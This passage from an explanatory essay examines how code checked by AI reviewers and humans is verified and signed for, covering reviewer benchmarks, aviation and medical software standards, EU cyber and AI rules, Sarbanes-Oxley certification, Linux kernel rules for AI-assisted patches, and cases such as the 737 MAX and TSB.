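Even then, somebody has to check that the bugs used to test reviewers are real. Yang and colleagues inspected 40 of the bugs they had collected and judged 37 to be valid. In *RTLReviewBench*, six supposedly buggy designs turned out to work correctly, and they had accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

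The test also needs some correct code, because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every planted defect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed less than 2% of the buggy designs in *RTLReviewBench*, but it also rejected 59% of the correct ones. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how well coding agents repair rule violations, left five of its 30 pull requests free of planted defects. For each defect, the study set the scoring rule before opening the pull request, and confirmed that the rule detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original.

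A reviewer should get credit only for describing the right fault. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

An AI reviewer earns no wage, so a fine can't make it more careful. But it's much easier to test than a person. A company can give it hundreds of planted faults, which might bore or offend a human reviewer, and can replace it if another model does better. The results go out of date quickly, since the best catch rate in Yang and colleagues' test rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months as newer models came out. The company should also test on its own code, because performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code bases.

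The company that runs the AI reviewer has a financial reason to make its reviews less thorough. Yang and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort could raise the share of bugs a model caught from 36% to 57%, at about 23 times the cost. A vendor that sells reviews at a fixed price could cut its computing cost by about 96% by choosing the lowest effort setting. Customers would still get a review of every change and might not notice that it caught fewer bugs.

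Planted faults could reveal the difference. If a customer tested the service with 85 similar faults before and after such a switch, it would have about a four in five chance of detecting a drop from 57% to 36%. At $2 a review, each round of testing would cost $170.

The penalty then has to fall on whoever chose the cheaper setting and kept the savings. A contract might require the vendor to refund its fees if the catch rate falls below an agreed level, and legal liability and insurance can add pressure. The audit condition still applies, but *e* is now the vendor's saving rather than an engineer's effort.

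The vendor shouldn't choose the planted faults, since it could get an impressive catch rate by choosing easy ones. A manager whose bonus depends on that rate has the same temptation. Somebody who would suffer from a missed fault is a better choice. At the payroll service, that might be a client who remembers an employee getting the wrong payslip after changing tax status mid-month.

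## What do regulators accept as enough checking?

Regulators can't check forever, so they list the tests, reviews and records a maker has to produce. Once these exist, the maker may legally sell the product without further checking. Whether the code is correct by then depends on what is on the list and on whether somebody confirms that the maker did the work.

### Aircraft software

Aviation has one of the most detailed lists. RTCA, a US standards organization, published the aircraft software standard DO-178C in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the rules. A company that chooses it should satisfy every objective that applies to its software. European regulators give closely matching guidance.

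The process works roughly as follows.

1. Engineers work out how bad it would be if a function of the aircraft failed. This determines the software's level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).
2. The developers write general requirements, then detailed ones, then code. They record which requirement each part of the code serves.
3. Reviewers check each stage against the one before it, and testers write tests from the requirements.
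4. The team measures how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.
5. The company gives the authority its plans and a summary of the work, and keeps the other records available.

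The coverage rule for level A sets a finite stopping point for testing. A decision that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests can be enough to show that each condition affects the outcome.

Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, gives these numbers of objectives.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
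|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

In DO-178C, independence means that someone other than an item's developer checks it. The standard also allows a tool to do the check instead, so it doesn't rule out an AI reviewer in principle.

The standard counts objectives instead of failures because nobody can test for a failure rate as low as the target. Catastrophic failures should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many. The standard requires a fixed amount of careful work instead, but it doesn't fully explain why that work should be enough. NASA researchers later wrote a report for the FAA that tried to spell out the arguments DO-178C contains or implies.

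The FAA can also choose not to take part in its usual exchanges with the company. In that case, the company can treat the objectives for those exchanges as met once it has produced the required records.

### Tools whose output nobody checks

A companion standard, DO-330, covers developers' tools. If a tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output, the company has to qualify the tool by producing evidence that it can be trusted for that job. According to Rapita Systems, a company has to qualify a verification tool if it doesn't plan to review the tool's output manually.

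There are five qualification levels, and level 1 is the strictest. This is how the FAA's table would apply to AI tools.

| What the tool does, with nobody checking its output | For level A software | For level D software |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Checks code, and its results also justify skipping some other step | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Checks code, and replaces only that check | Level 5 | Level 5 |

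Aviation regulators demand much more of a tool that writes code than of one that checks it, because the first can put a fault into the aircraft, while the second can only miss a fault that something else introduced. That reasoning is weaker when the same model writes and reviews the code, because it can overlook the same faults in both roles.

A level 1 tool needs nearly as much evidence as level A software itself, so a large language model cannot qualify at that level for now. Level 5 looks more achievable, because the company mainly has to state what the tool is supposed to detect and show that it does so. This works for a tool that looks for one forbidden instruction, but a company would have trouble showing that a reviewer "finds logic errors" if it catches 72% of known bugs.

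ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists further obstacles. AI results are probabilistic, while a qualified tool is expected to behave predictably. It may also be impossible to estimate how many faults the tool misses or to explain its decisions. The slides conclude that a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

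An aircraft maker can have an AI agent write code today, but people or qualified tools must verify it as thoroughly as if a person had written it. An AI reviewer can point out faults, but its approval doesn't count toward the required checks. This avoids the regress of AI checking AI, though it leaves the shortage of human reviewers in place.

Mathematical proofs have an easier route to regulatory acceptance. The FAA recognizes a formal methods supplement to DO-178C that allows proofs to replace some reviews and tests. The proof checker also needs to be qualified, but a small program that applies fixed rules is a far better candidate for qualification than a language model.

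### Payment cards and medical devices

The payment-card industry requires much less. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, wrote *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), a private standard that shops agree to by contract. Wizer (2025), a security training company, quotes requirement 6.2.3, under which custom software must be reviewed for security weaknesses before release. The review can be manual, automated or both.

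The rules about who may review and approve a change apply only to manual review. WithPCI's page on requirement 6.2.3.1 quotes them: the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know about secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer.

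Under 6.2.3.1, a small shop whose only programmer reviews the code by hand needs two more people, but if it switches to an automated reviewer, the requirement's wording no longer applies. Someone still has to authorize the change, because the standard's separate change control rules require documented approval, but that person doesn't have to know anything about code.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments* confirms that using AI doesn't remove any existing requirement. The Council is stricter with the outside assessors who check companies' compliance. *CTO POV*, an article by the payments company Flywire, explains that lead assessors must review and approve everything AI generates for an assessment. A person must therefore approve the assessor's report on a company's code, even where a machine is allowed to review the code itself.

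Even a perfect review under 6.2.3 wouldn't necessarily catch the double discount, because the requirement covers security weaknesses and not wrong prices.

Medical-device rules are closer to aviation's. Under the international standard IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, software is in class A if it can't cause injury, class B if it could cause minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Class A software needs requirements and testing. Class B adds checks on the program's structure and its individual parts, and class C adds a detailed design.

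ISO 13485, a medical device standard, also requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems, in proportion to the risk. A manufacturer that used an AI reviewer in its quality system would need evidence that the reviewer works for its intended job, but would have more freedom than under DO-330 to decide how much evidence is enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration used to require that each formal design review include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. In February 2026 it replaced those rules with ones based on ISO 13485, which require people from the relevant departments and other specialists but don't explicitly require an independent reviewer. Companies can still require one, and many presumably will.

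### What makers may certify themselves in Europe

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to most software and connected devices sold there. The maker has to ensure that each product is assessed against a list of security requirements, such as having no known exploitable weaknesses when it goes on sale. Who may do the assessment depends on the product.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses it |
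|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A photo editor | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, smart door locks | The maker, if it fully applies recognized standards or holds a suitable European certificate; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

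Makers of free and open-source software in the two "important" classes may assess it themselves if they publish the technical documentation, which at least lets outsiders check their reasoning.

In the usual procedure, an outside assessor, called a notified body, examines the maker's documents and samples of critical parts, runs tests or has them run, and issues a certificate. The maker then has to report any change that might affect the product's compliance and get additional approval for it. That was easier when products changed a few times a year. A maker whose agents merge hundreds of changes a day needs a dependable way to decide which ones to report.

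The Act's list requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" without specifying who or what performs them, and nothing in it requires a human to read the code. StrongDM's product appears to fall into class I, which includes software that controls access to sensitive systems. If so, the company's ban on human review could comply with the Act, provided it can demonstrate security another way.

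The maker finally signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the product and the maker, states that the product complies with EU law, and lists the standards used and any certificate. The declaration must state that the maker issues it under its sole responsibility, and must include the signatory's name, position and signature. It doesn't have to name anyone who reviewed the code. By drawing it up, the maker assumes responsibility for the product's compliance, and breaking the main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

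So the declaration does more to settle who is accountable than who checks the reviewers. It makes clear which company answers for the product, even if all the evidence that the product is secure came from that company.

The Act isn't fully in force yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, duties to report security problems began on September 11, 2026, and the main obligations start on December 11, 2027. SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward* reports that a European standards body released 17 draft standards in August and expected final versions by December 2026. Makers of class I products can't self-assess against a recognized standard until that standard exists, so if the standards are late, more makers will need an outside body to assess their products.

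Most of this doesn't apply to our online shop, because the Act generally doesn't cover websites unless they support the functions of a product such as an app or a device.

### Who checks the assessors?

The chain for a firewall sold in the EU runs upward like this.

1. A notified body checks the maker.
2. A national authority checks the notified body before approving it and monitors it afterwards. It may leave this work to the country's national accreditation body, an organization that assesses whether inspectors and laboratories are competent.
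3. Accreditation bodies from other countries check the national accreditation body. EU law requires this "peer evaluation", which an association called European co-operation for Accreditation organizes.

Each accreditation body therefore checks others and is later checked itself, much like the guards in Hurwicz's circle. An evaluator may likewise be lenient in the hope of leniency in return. EU law reduces this temptation by prohibiting accreditation bodies from competing with each other, so they can't win customers by being lenient with them. But the bodies also work from the same international standards, and if those omit something important, all of them may overlook it.

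The Commission and other member states can also object to a new notified body, within two weeks if the body has an accreditation certificate or two months if it doesn't. The Commission can later investigate a notified body's competence and ask the country concerned to withdraw its approval.

A notified body also can't tie its assessors' pay to the number of assessments or their results, and it normally has to carry liability insurance. But the maker chooses the body, and the body depends on makers for its fees. To prevent makers from shopping around, the Act requires them to declare that they haven't filed the same application with another body, and it requires notified bodies to tell each other about certificates they refuse.

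A similar system failed badly at the French breast implant maker PIP. The German company TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, repeatedly inspected the company's quality system while PIP hid that it was filling implants with industrial silicone. Because nobody in the chain had tested what was in the implants, the fraud went undetected until French inspectors discovered it in 2010.

### Does the EU require human oversight of coding tools?

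Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

AI coding tools mostly fall outside this rule. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it's a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves a listed purpose, such as credit scoring, hiring or running the electricity grid. Writing software isn't on that list, and a coding agent that writes the software for a medical scanner isn't itself a component of the scanner.

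An AI reviewer can become high-risk because of how it is used, since the list includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. A company that used an AI reviewer's scores to decide which programmers to promote could well be covered, but a company that used the same tool only to find bugs would not.

Article 14 also concerns how a system is used, not how it is built. If an AI agent writes a program that scores loan applicants, the bank's staff must be able to overrule the scores, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read the code.

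The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated July 8, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

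### The 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking on its own 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it lets approved employees of the manufacturer make many of the compliance findings on its behalf. For example, it delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. Software companies turn to AI review because they also have too few engineers to check everything.

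During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that the FAA hadn't understood MCAS well enough to judge it properly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognize it and respond correctly. Boeing's simulator tests hadn't included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

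More code review would probably not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS apparently did what its requirements called for. The requirements were wrong, and so was the judgment about how dangerous a failure would be. DO-178C can't correct that judgment, because it takes the severity of a failure as given and bases its objectives on it. If engineers underestimate the danger, the standard requires too few objectives, and the software can satisfy all of them without being checked enough.

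The employees who acted for the FAA also had a conflict of interest, since Boeing paid their salaries. A 2020 congressional investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the these employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure. The independence required by the table of objectives doesn't protect against this, because two people can be independent of each other and still be under pressure from the same manager.

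In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which company employees may act for it. The law also requires the FAA itself to examine assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on critical design features. Separately, the FAA took over issuing the final certificate for each new MAX from Boeing. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks, so that inspectors could compare the results.

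### Auditors after Enron

Financial auditing has had the same problem for longer. Investors can't check a company's books, so they rely on an auditor, whom the company pays. Before 2002, US audit firms mostly checked each other. Arthur Andersen was the auditor of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. A few weeks later, the rival firm Deloitte published a clean report from its regular peer review of Andersen.

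Congress replaced this circle with a chain of oversight in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also required executives to certify their companies' accounts. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies and at least every three years otherwise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Congress, which voters elect, controls the SEC's funding and powers.

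That chain of oversight led to a dispute over who was ultimately accountable. The law let the SEC remove board members only for serious misconduct or failure, and the president could presumably remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that two layers of protection from removal were too many, because they left nobody the public could hold responsible. "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote. The SEC can now remove board members at will, which makes the board more accountable but also easier to pressure.

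In its 2023 inspections, the board found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined, and in 39% the following year. These figures overstate the failure rate across all audits because inspectors deliberately choose risky ones. The accounts in a deficient audit may still be correct, but the auditor signed without enough evidence, much like a reviewer who approves code without checking it properly.

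Some countries didn't let the board inspect their auditors, so Phillip Lamoreaux could test whether the inspections help. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), he found that foreign auditors who could face inspection reported serious weaknesses in their clients more often, and that those clients manipulated earnings less. The countries may differ in other ways, but this is better evidence than a count of deficiencies.

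Inspectors can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained the board's confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and used them to improve the files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The locations of planted faults can leak in the same way.

### Can checking become a ritual?

The sociologist Susan Shapiro described the general problem in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). People who can't check on those they depend on turn to guardians such as regulators, auditors and insurers. But most people can't check on the guardians either, so adding another guardian when trust fails gives them somebody else they have to trust. Detailed procedures can also help a dishonest person by showing what an honest record looks like.

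Michael Power, an accounting professor, took the criticism further in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly check an organization's control systems rather than its work. Organizations then put their effort into being easy to audit, and the audit reassures people without giving them much information. When an audit fails, people usually demand more audits, so the failure doesn't discredit the method. The PIP inspections closely fit this description.

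AI could make such rituals take much less work. ELISA's slides give two examples of useful work for AI: writing requirements for existing code by working out what it was meant to do, and generating tests from written descriptions. Suppose one agent describes a wrong formula in a program as a requirement, and a second agent writes tests from that requirement. Every line then matches a requirement and every test passes, even though the formula is wrong. Writing requirements this way makes sense for old software such as Linux, which may never have had any, but they are only a useful check if somebody who knows what the software should do reads them and objects to any that are wrong.

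Defenders of DO-178C reply that the process seems to work, since no airliner is known to have crashed because software certified to the highest level failed to meet its requirements. That record is impressive, but it is partly due to backup systems and trained pilots. Critics also tend to underrate the value of detailed records, which allowed investigators of the 737 MAX crashes to reconstruct who had assumed what.

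The best reply to Shapiro and Power comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental auditors whom the factories chose and paid. Their audits were a ritual in Power's sense, because they reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

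For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied than those under the original arrangement, and the factories polluted less.

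The researchers mainly changed who chose and paid the people in the chain, rather than adding another level to it. The Cyber Resilience Act does some of this by separating assessors' pay from their results, but it still lets makers choose their assessor. A regulator could go further by assigning notified bodies at random and having a different laboratory retest a sample of the products they approve.

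## What does a person who signs for code take on?

The checks that regulators require usually end with a signature. Signing settles in advance who has to explain the code, and sometimes whom a regulator can punish for it, but it doesn't remove any faults. A developer who submits a change and a chief executive who certifies the accounts make very different promises, and neither promises that the code is correct.

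### The developer's sign-off

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Its developers adopted a sign-off rule in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. Each patch, or proposed change, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. Anyone who adds this line certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's license. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another sign-off, so a patch can collect several on its way to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

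The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works. A separate line, "Reviewed-by", records that somebody has inspected the patch and believes it is sound, though under the kernel's rules the reviewer gives no guarantee either.

The Linux kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* adds duties for patches written with AI. AI agents may not add a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the license, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An agent that looks for bugs must say what it couldn't test, and must never send anything to the maintainers itself. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the rule grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, where human accountability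 for patches was non-negotiable.

The Linux kernel has had much less success in recording where contributors used AI. Its documentation for version 7.0 asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the model. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal to replace the model's name with "LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising. At least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches. Corbet recalled that the names were meant to help the project find affected patches if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model turned out to tend to introduce a certain kind of security hole.

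By October the maintainers wanted to drop the tag disclosing AI use. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried it, although developers believed AI use was far more common. Some contributors hadn't heard of the requirement and others ignored it. Torvalds argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. The current documentation no longer mentions the tag. According to LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but in the accompanying message. *Corporate Linux* objects that it will be hard to tell later whether AI code caused a defect.

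A maintainer can enforce the sign-off requirement because a missing sign-off is obvious. But if a patch has no "Assisted-by" line, the maintainer can't tell whether the contributor used AI without disclosing it. Nor does a sign-off show whether the contributor reviewed the AI-generated code.

Linux kernel developers don't rely on the signer alone. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that they now run several AI models on each patch to weed out invented problems. The best available count contradicts Posch's claim that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. For that count, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects, added 36 well-known projects and organizations, and classified the 281 AI policies they found.

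| What the policy does | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI for code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI for code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing or testing | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

Fewer than half of the policies state who is accountable, and the researchers found AI policies in only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects, about 12%. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, also found that some projects ask contributors to disclose "significant" or "meaningful" AI use without defining either word.

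GitHub says in *Code review in the age of AI* that the developer who hits "Merge" is accountable for code that came partly from a model. This answer is convenient for GitHub, which sells a coding agent, but it's also clear and easy to apply. The article describes a merge button that didn't work without another developer's approval. GitHub enforces this only where a project turns the rule on, and a developer working alone can merge anything. That developer is just as accountable under GitHub's principle, though nobody else has looked at the code.

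### Who does the work behind the signature?

A contributor who signs without checking leaves the checking to somebody else. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked reviewers about this. It appears to be the same survey that found lower initial trust in AI-written changes. The researchers emailed developers who had reviewed code in projects with known AI contributions and others from established open-source projects, and posted the survey on LinkedIn. They received 261 responses over two months and kept 239.

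Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept each of eight kinds of change that had passed the automated tests, without asking for more explanation. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for seven of the eight.

| Kind of change | Written by a human | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
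| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Logins and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap between AI and human code is largest for reorganized code, where the reviewer has to trust the author that nothing else has changed. It is small for security code because reviewers want an explanation whoever wrote it. The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, since the question about human code always came first and the question about AI code drew more attention to the need for a human explanation.

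Before they would review an AI-written change, about 42% of respondents required evidence that a known human would maintain it, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of who wrote the code.

Most respondents (77.8%) reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Of the 128 usable answers to a question about unequal effort, 43% described strain or frustration at doing work that the submitter had passed on. One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining and checking that a submitter leaves to the reviewer.

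The survey didn't measure anyone's hours, and people who resent AI submissions may have been more likely to respond. Some evidence from actual behavior points the same way as the survey, though less dramatically. A study by Zhong and colleagues, which the survey paper cites, covered 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

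Reviewers also reported what persuades them that a newcomer stands behind an AI-written change. 82.4% rated a professional response to the first feedback as highly or extremely influential, while only 23.4% said the same of an active GitHub profile. This makes sense, because AI can write a polished description for someone who doesn't understand the change, but that person will find it harder to answer unexpected questions about it. An agent can draft those answers too, so a good response may become less reliable evidence.

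### The executive's signature

Suppose the online shop has grown into a company listed on a US stock exchange. The code that handles its discounts now affects the revenue it reports to investors, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, applies indirectly to that code, mainly through three sections.

- **Section 302** requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts give a fair picture. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls and state that they have evaluated them.
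- **Section 404** requires management to assess each year whether the controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give a separate opinion.
- **Section 906** adds a certification with criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is willful, the limits are 20 years and $5 million.

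None of these sections mentions code review. Code matters because software does most of the accounting, and a typical company connects the two roughly like this:

1. The shop's program calculates each discount and records the sale. The auditor tests the calculation on some orders and finds that it's right.
2. That test says little about next month if anyone can alter the program in the meantime. The company therefore requires testing and approval for every change, and doesn't let the person who wrote a change put it into service alone. This is called separation of duties.
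3. The auditor picks a sample of changes and looks for the test results and approvals.
4. If these controls work, the auditor can rely on the earlier test of the calculation. US auditing standards allow this even from one year to the next, as long as the auditor confirms that the calculation hasn't changed.

An auditor who looks at 25 changes and finds an approval for each has learned only a little. If 10% of all changes had skipped approval, a sample of that size would still have about a 7% chance of containing none of them. All 25 records would also look perfect if reviewers had approved every change without reading it, because the auditor is testing only whether the approval happened.

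Coding agents can weaken the second step, because the engineer who instructs an agent may also approve its work. A cautious company would count that engineer as the author and require someone else's approval. Meta's RADAR avoids the problem by leaving code under financial-reporting controls to people.

### Certificates all the way up

The chief executive can't inspect any of this personally, so many companies collect sub-certifications from subordinates before the executives sign, though the Act doesn't require them. At the shop, an engineering manager might certify that the team followed the procedure for changes. The chief information officer then certifies that every engineering manager has confirmed this and that no serious problems are outstanding. The chief financial officer relies on that certificate and similar ones from other departments, and the chief executive relies on the chief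 financial officer.

All those statements can be true while customers still use the same discount code twice. The manager certified that the team followed a procedure, and the people above certified that they had heard nothing to the contrary. The final certificate also covers only what is material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. If the fault cost the shop $50,000 out of $500 million in sales, the chief executive's certificate would almost certainly still be accurate.

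This regress of accountability can leave the person at the top with a defense. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over an accounting fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

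Sub-certifications are still useful because they force managers to ask before a deadline whether anything is wrong, and they create a record of who said what. A manager who has to sign may also refuse, and executives can learn something from a refusal that they wouldn't from an unanswered email. But another level of certificates adds information only if somebody at that level checks the work.

### New York, Washington and London

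Other regimes ask executives to sign for security or reliability instead of accounts.

New York's financial regulator requires banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to file a cybersecurity statement every April, signed by the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. They either certify that the firm materially complied with the state's rules the previous year or acknowledge that it didn't, listing the sections it failed to meet and a timetable for fixing the problems. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years. The rules require written procedures for developing software securely, but a firm could meet that requirement without having a human read each change.

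The option to admit failure is sensible because an executive who can only certify compliance or refuse to file has a strong reason to certify. The regulator has punished inaccurate certificates, though it has mostly fined the firms. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities agreed to pay $3 million, partly because it had certified compliance before fully introducing a required login protection.

The US government tried something similar with its software suppliers. The Biden administration announced the policy in September 2022 and approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested to a list of secure development practices. One practice was to check for vulnerabilities with automated tools or something comparable, so the signer could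 truthfully attest even if nobody had read the code.

Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, withdrew that requirement on January 23, 2026, on the grounds that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still use the form, and each agency head remains responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, reports that the industry group SAFECode didn't find the attestation especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that the form left out some recommended practices. Lipner adds that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the full recommendations anyway. If so, signing added little burden for careful companies, and the form's value depended on whether it changed what careless companies did.

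The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, ties responsibility to a job rather than to an annual form. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a manager's part of the bank breaks the rules, regulators can penalize the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

| Signature or duty | Who takes it on | What the person states or owes |
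|---|---|---|
| Linux sign-off | The contributor and each maintainer who passes the patch on | The right to submit the code; for AI-written code, also that the submitter has reviewed it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The accounts are fair and the company has evaluated its controls |
| New York's annual statement | Highest-ranking executive and security chief | The firm materially complied, or where it didn't |
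| US software attestation (now optional for agencies) | Chief executive or authorized employee | The company followed certain development practices |
| UK senior managers regime | The manager responsible for the area | Reasonable steps to make sure the business follows the rules |

The Linux contributor is the only person in the table who is required to have read the code, and also has the least to lose. The executives risk fines or even prison, but those penalties are for what they said about a process or how they supervised it.

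### A letter that nobody tested

The clearest case of a signer being penalised for bad software is Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In April 2018 the bank, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over a weekend. Customers immediately had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking. The problems also affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months.

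The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) traces how the bank had satisfied itself that the system was ready.

1. TSB had hired SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish owner, to build and run the system. SABIS in turn used other suppliers, which told it that they were ready or expected to be. Their statements contained caveats.
2. SABIS wrote to TSB on April 5 that it was confident, referring to those statements. Some tests were unfinished.
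3. Abarca signed an attestation for a memo that recommended going ahead. One paragraph stated that SABIS was ready and that its confirmation could be relied on, without further explanation.
4. The bank's board never received the SABIS letter.

The technical causes were problems with configuration, capacity and coding. The Authority found that the SABIS letter was partly a statement of good intentions and that Abarca relied on it without enough investigation or challenge. It also found that Abarca hadn't made sure the bank formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches had gone badly. It didn't fault Abarca for failing to find the technical problems or for not reading the code. The fine was £116,600, cut to £81,620 because Abarca settled early.

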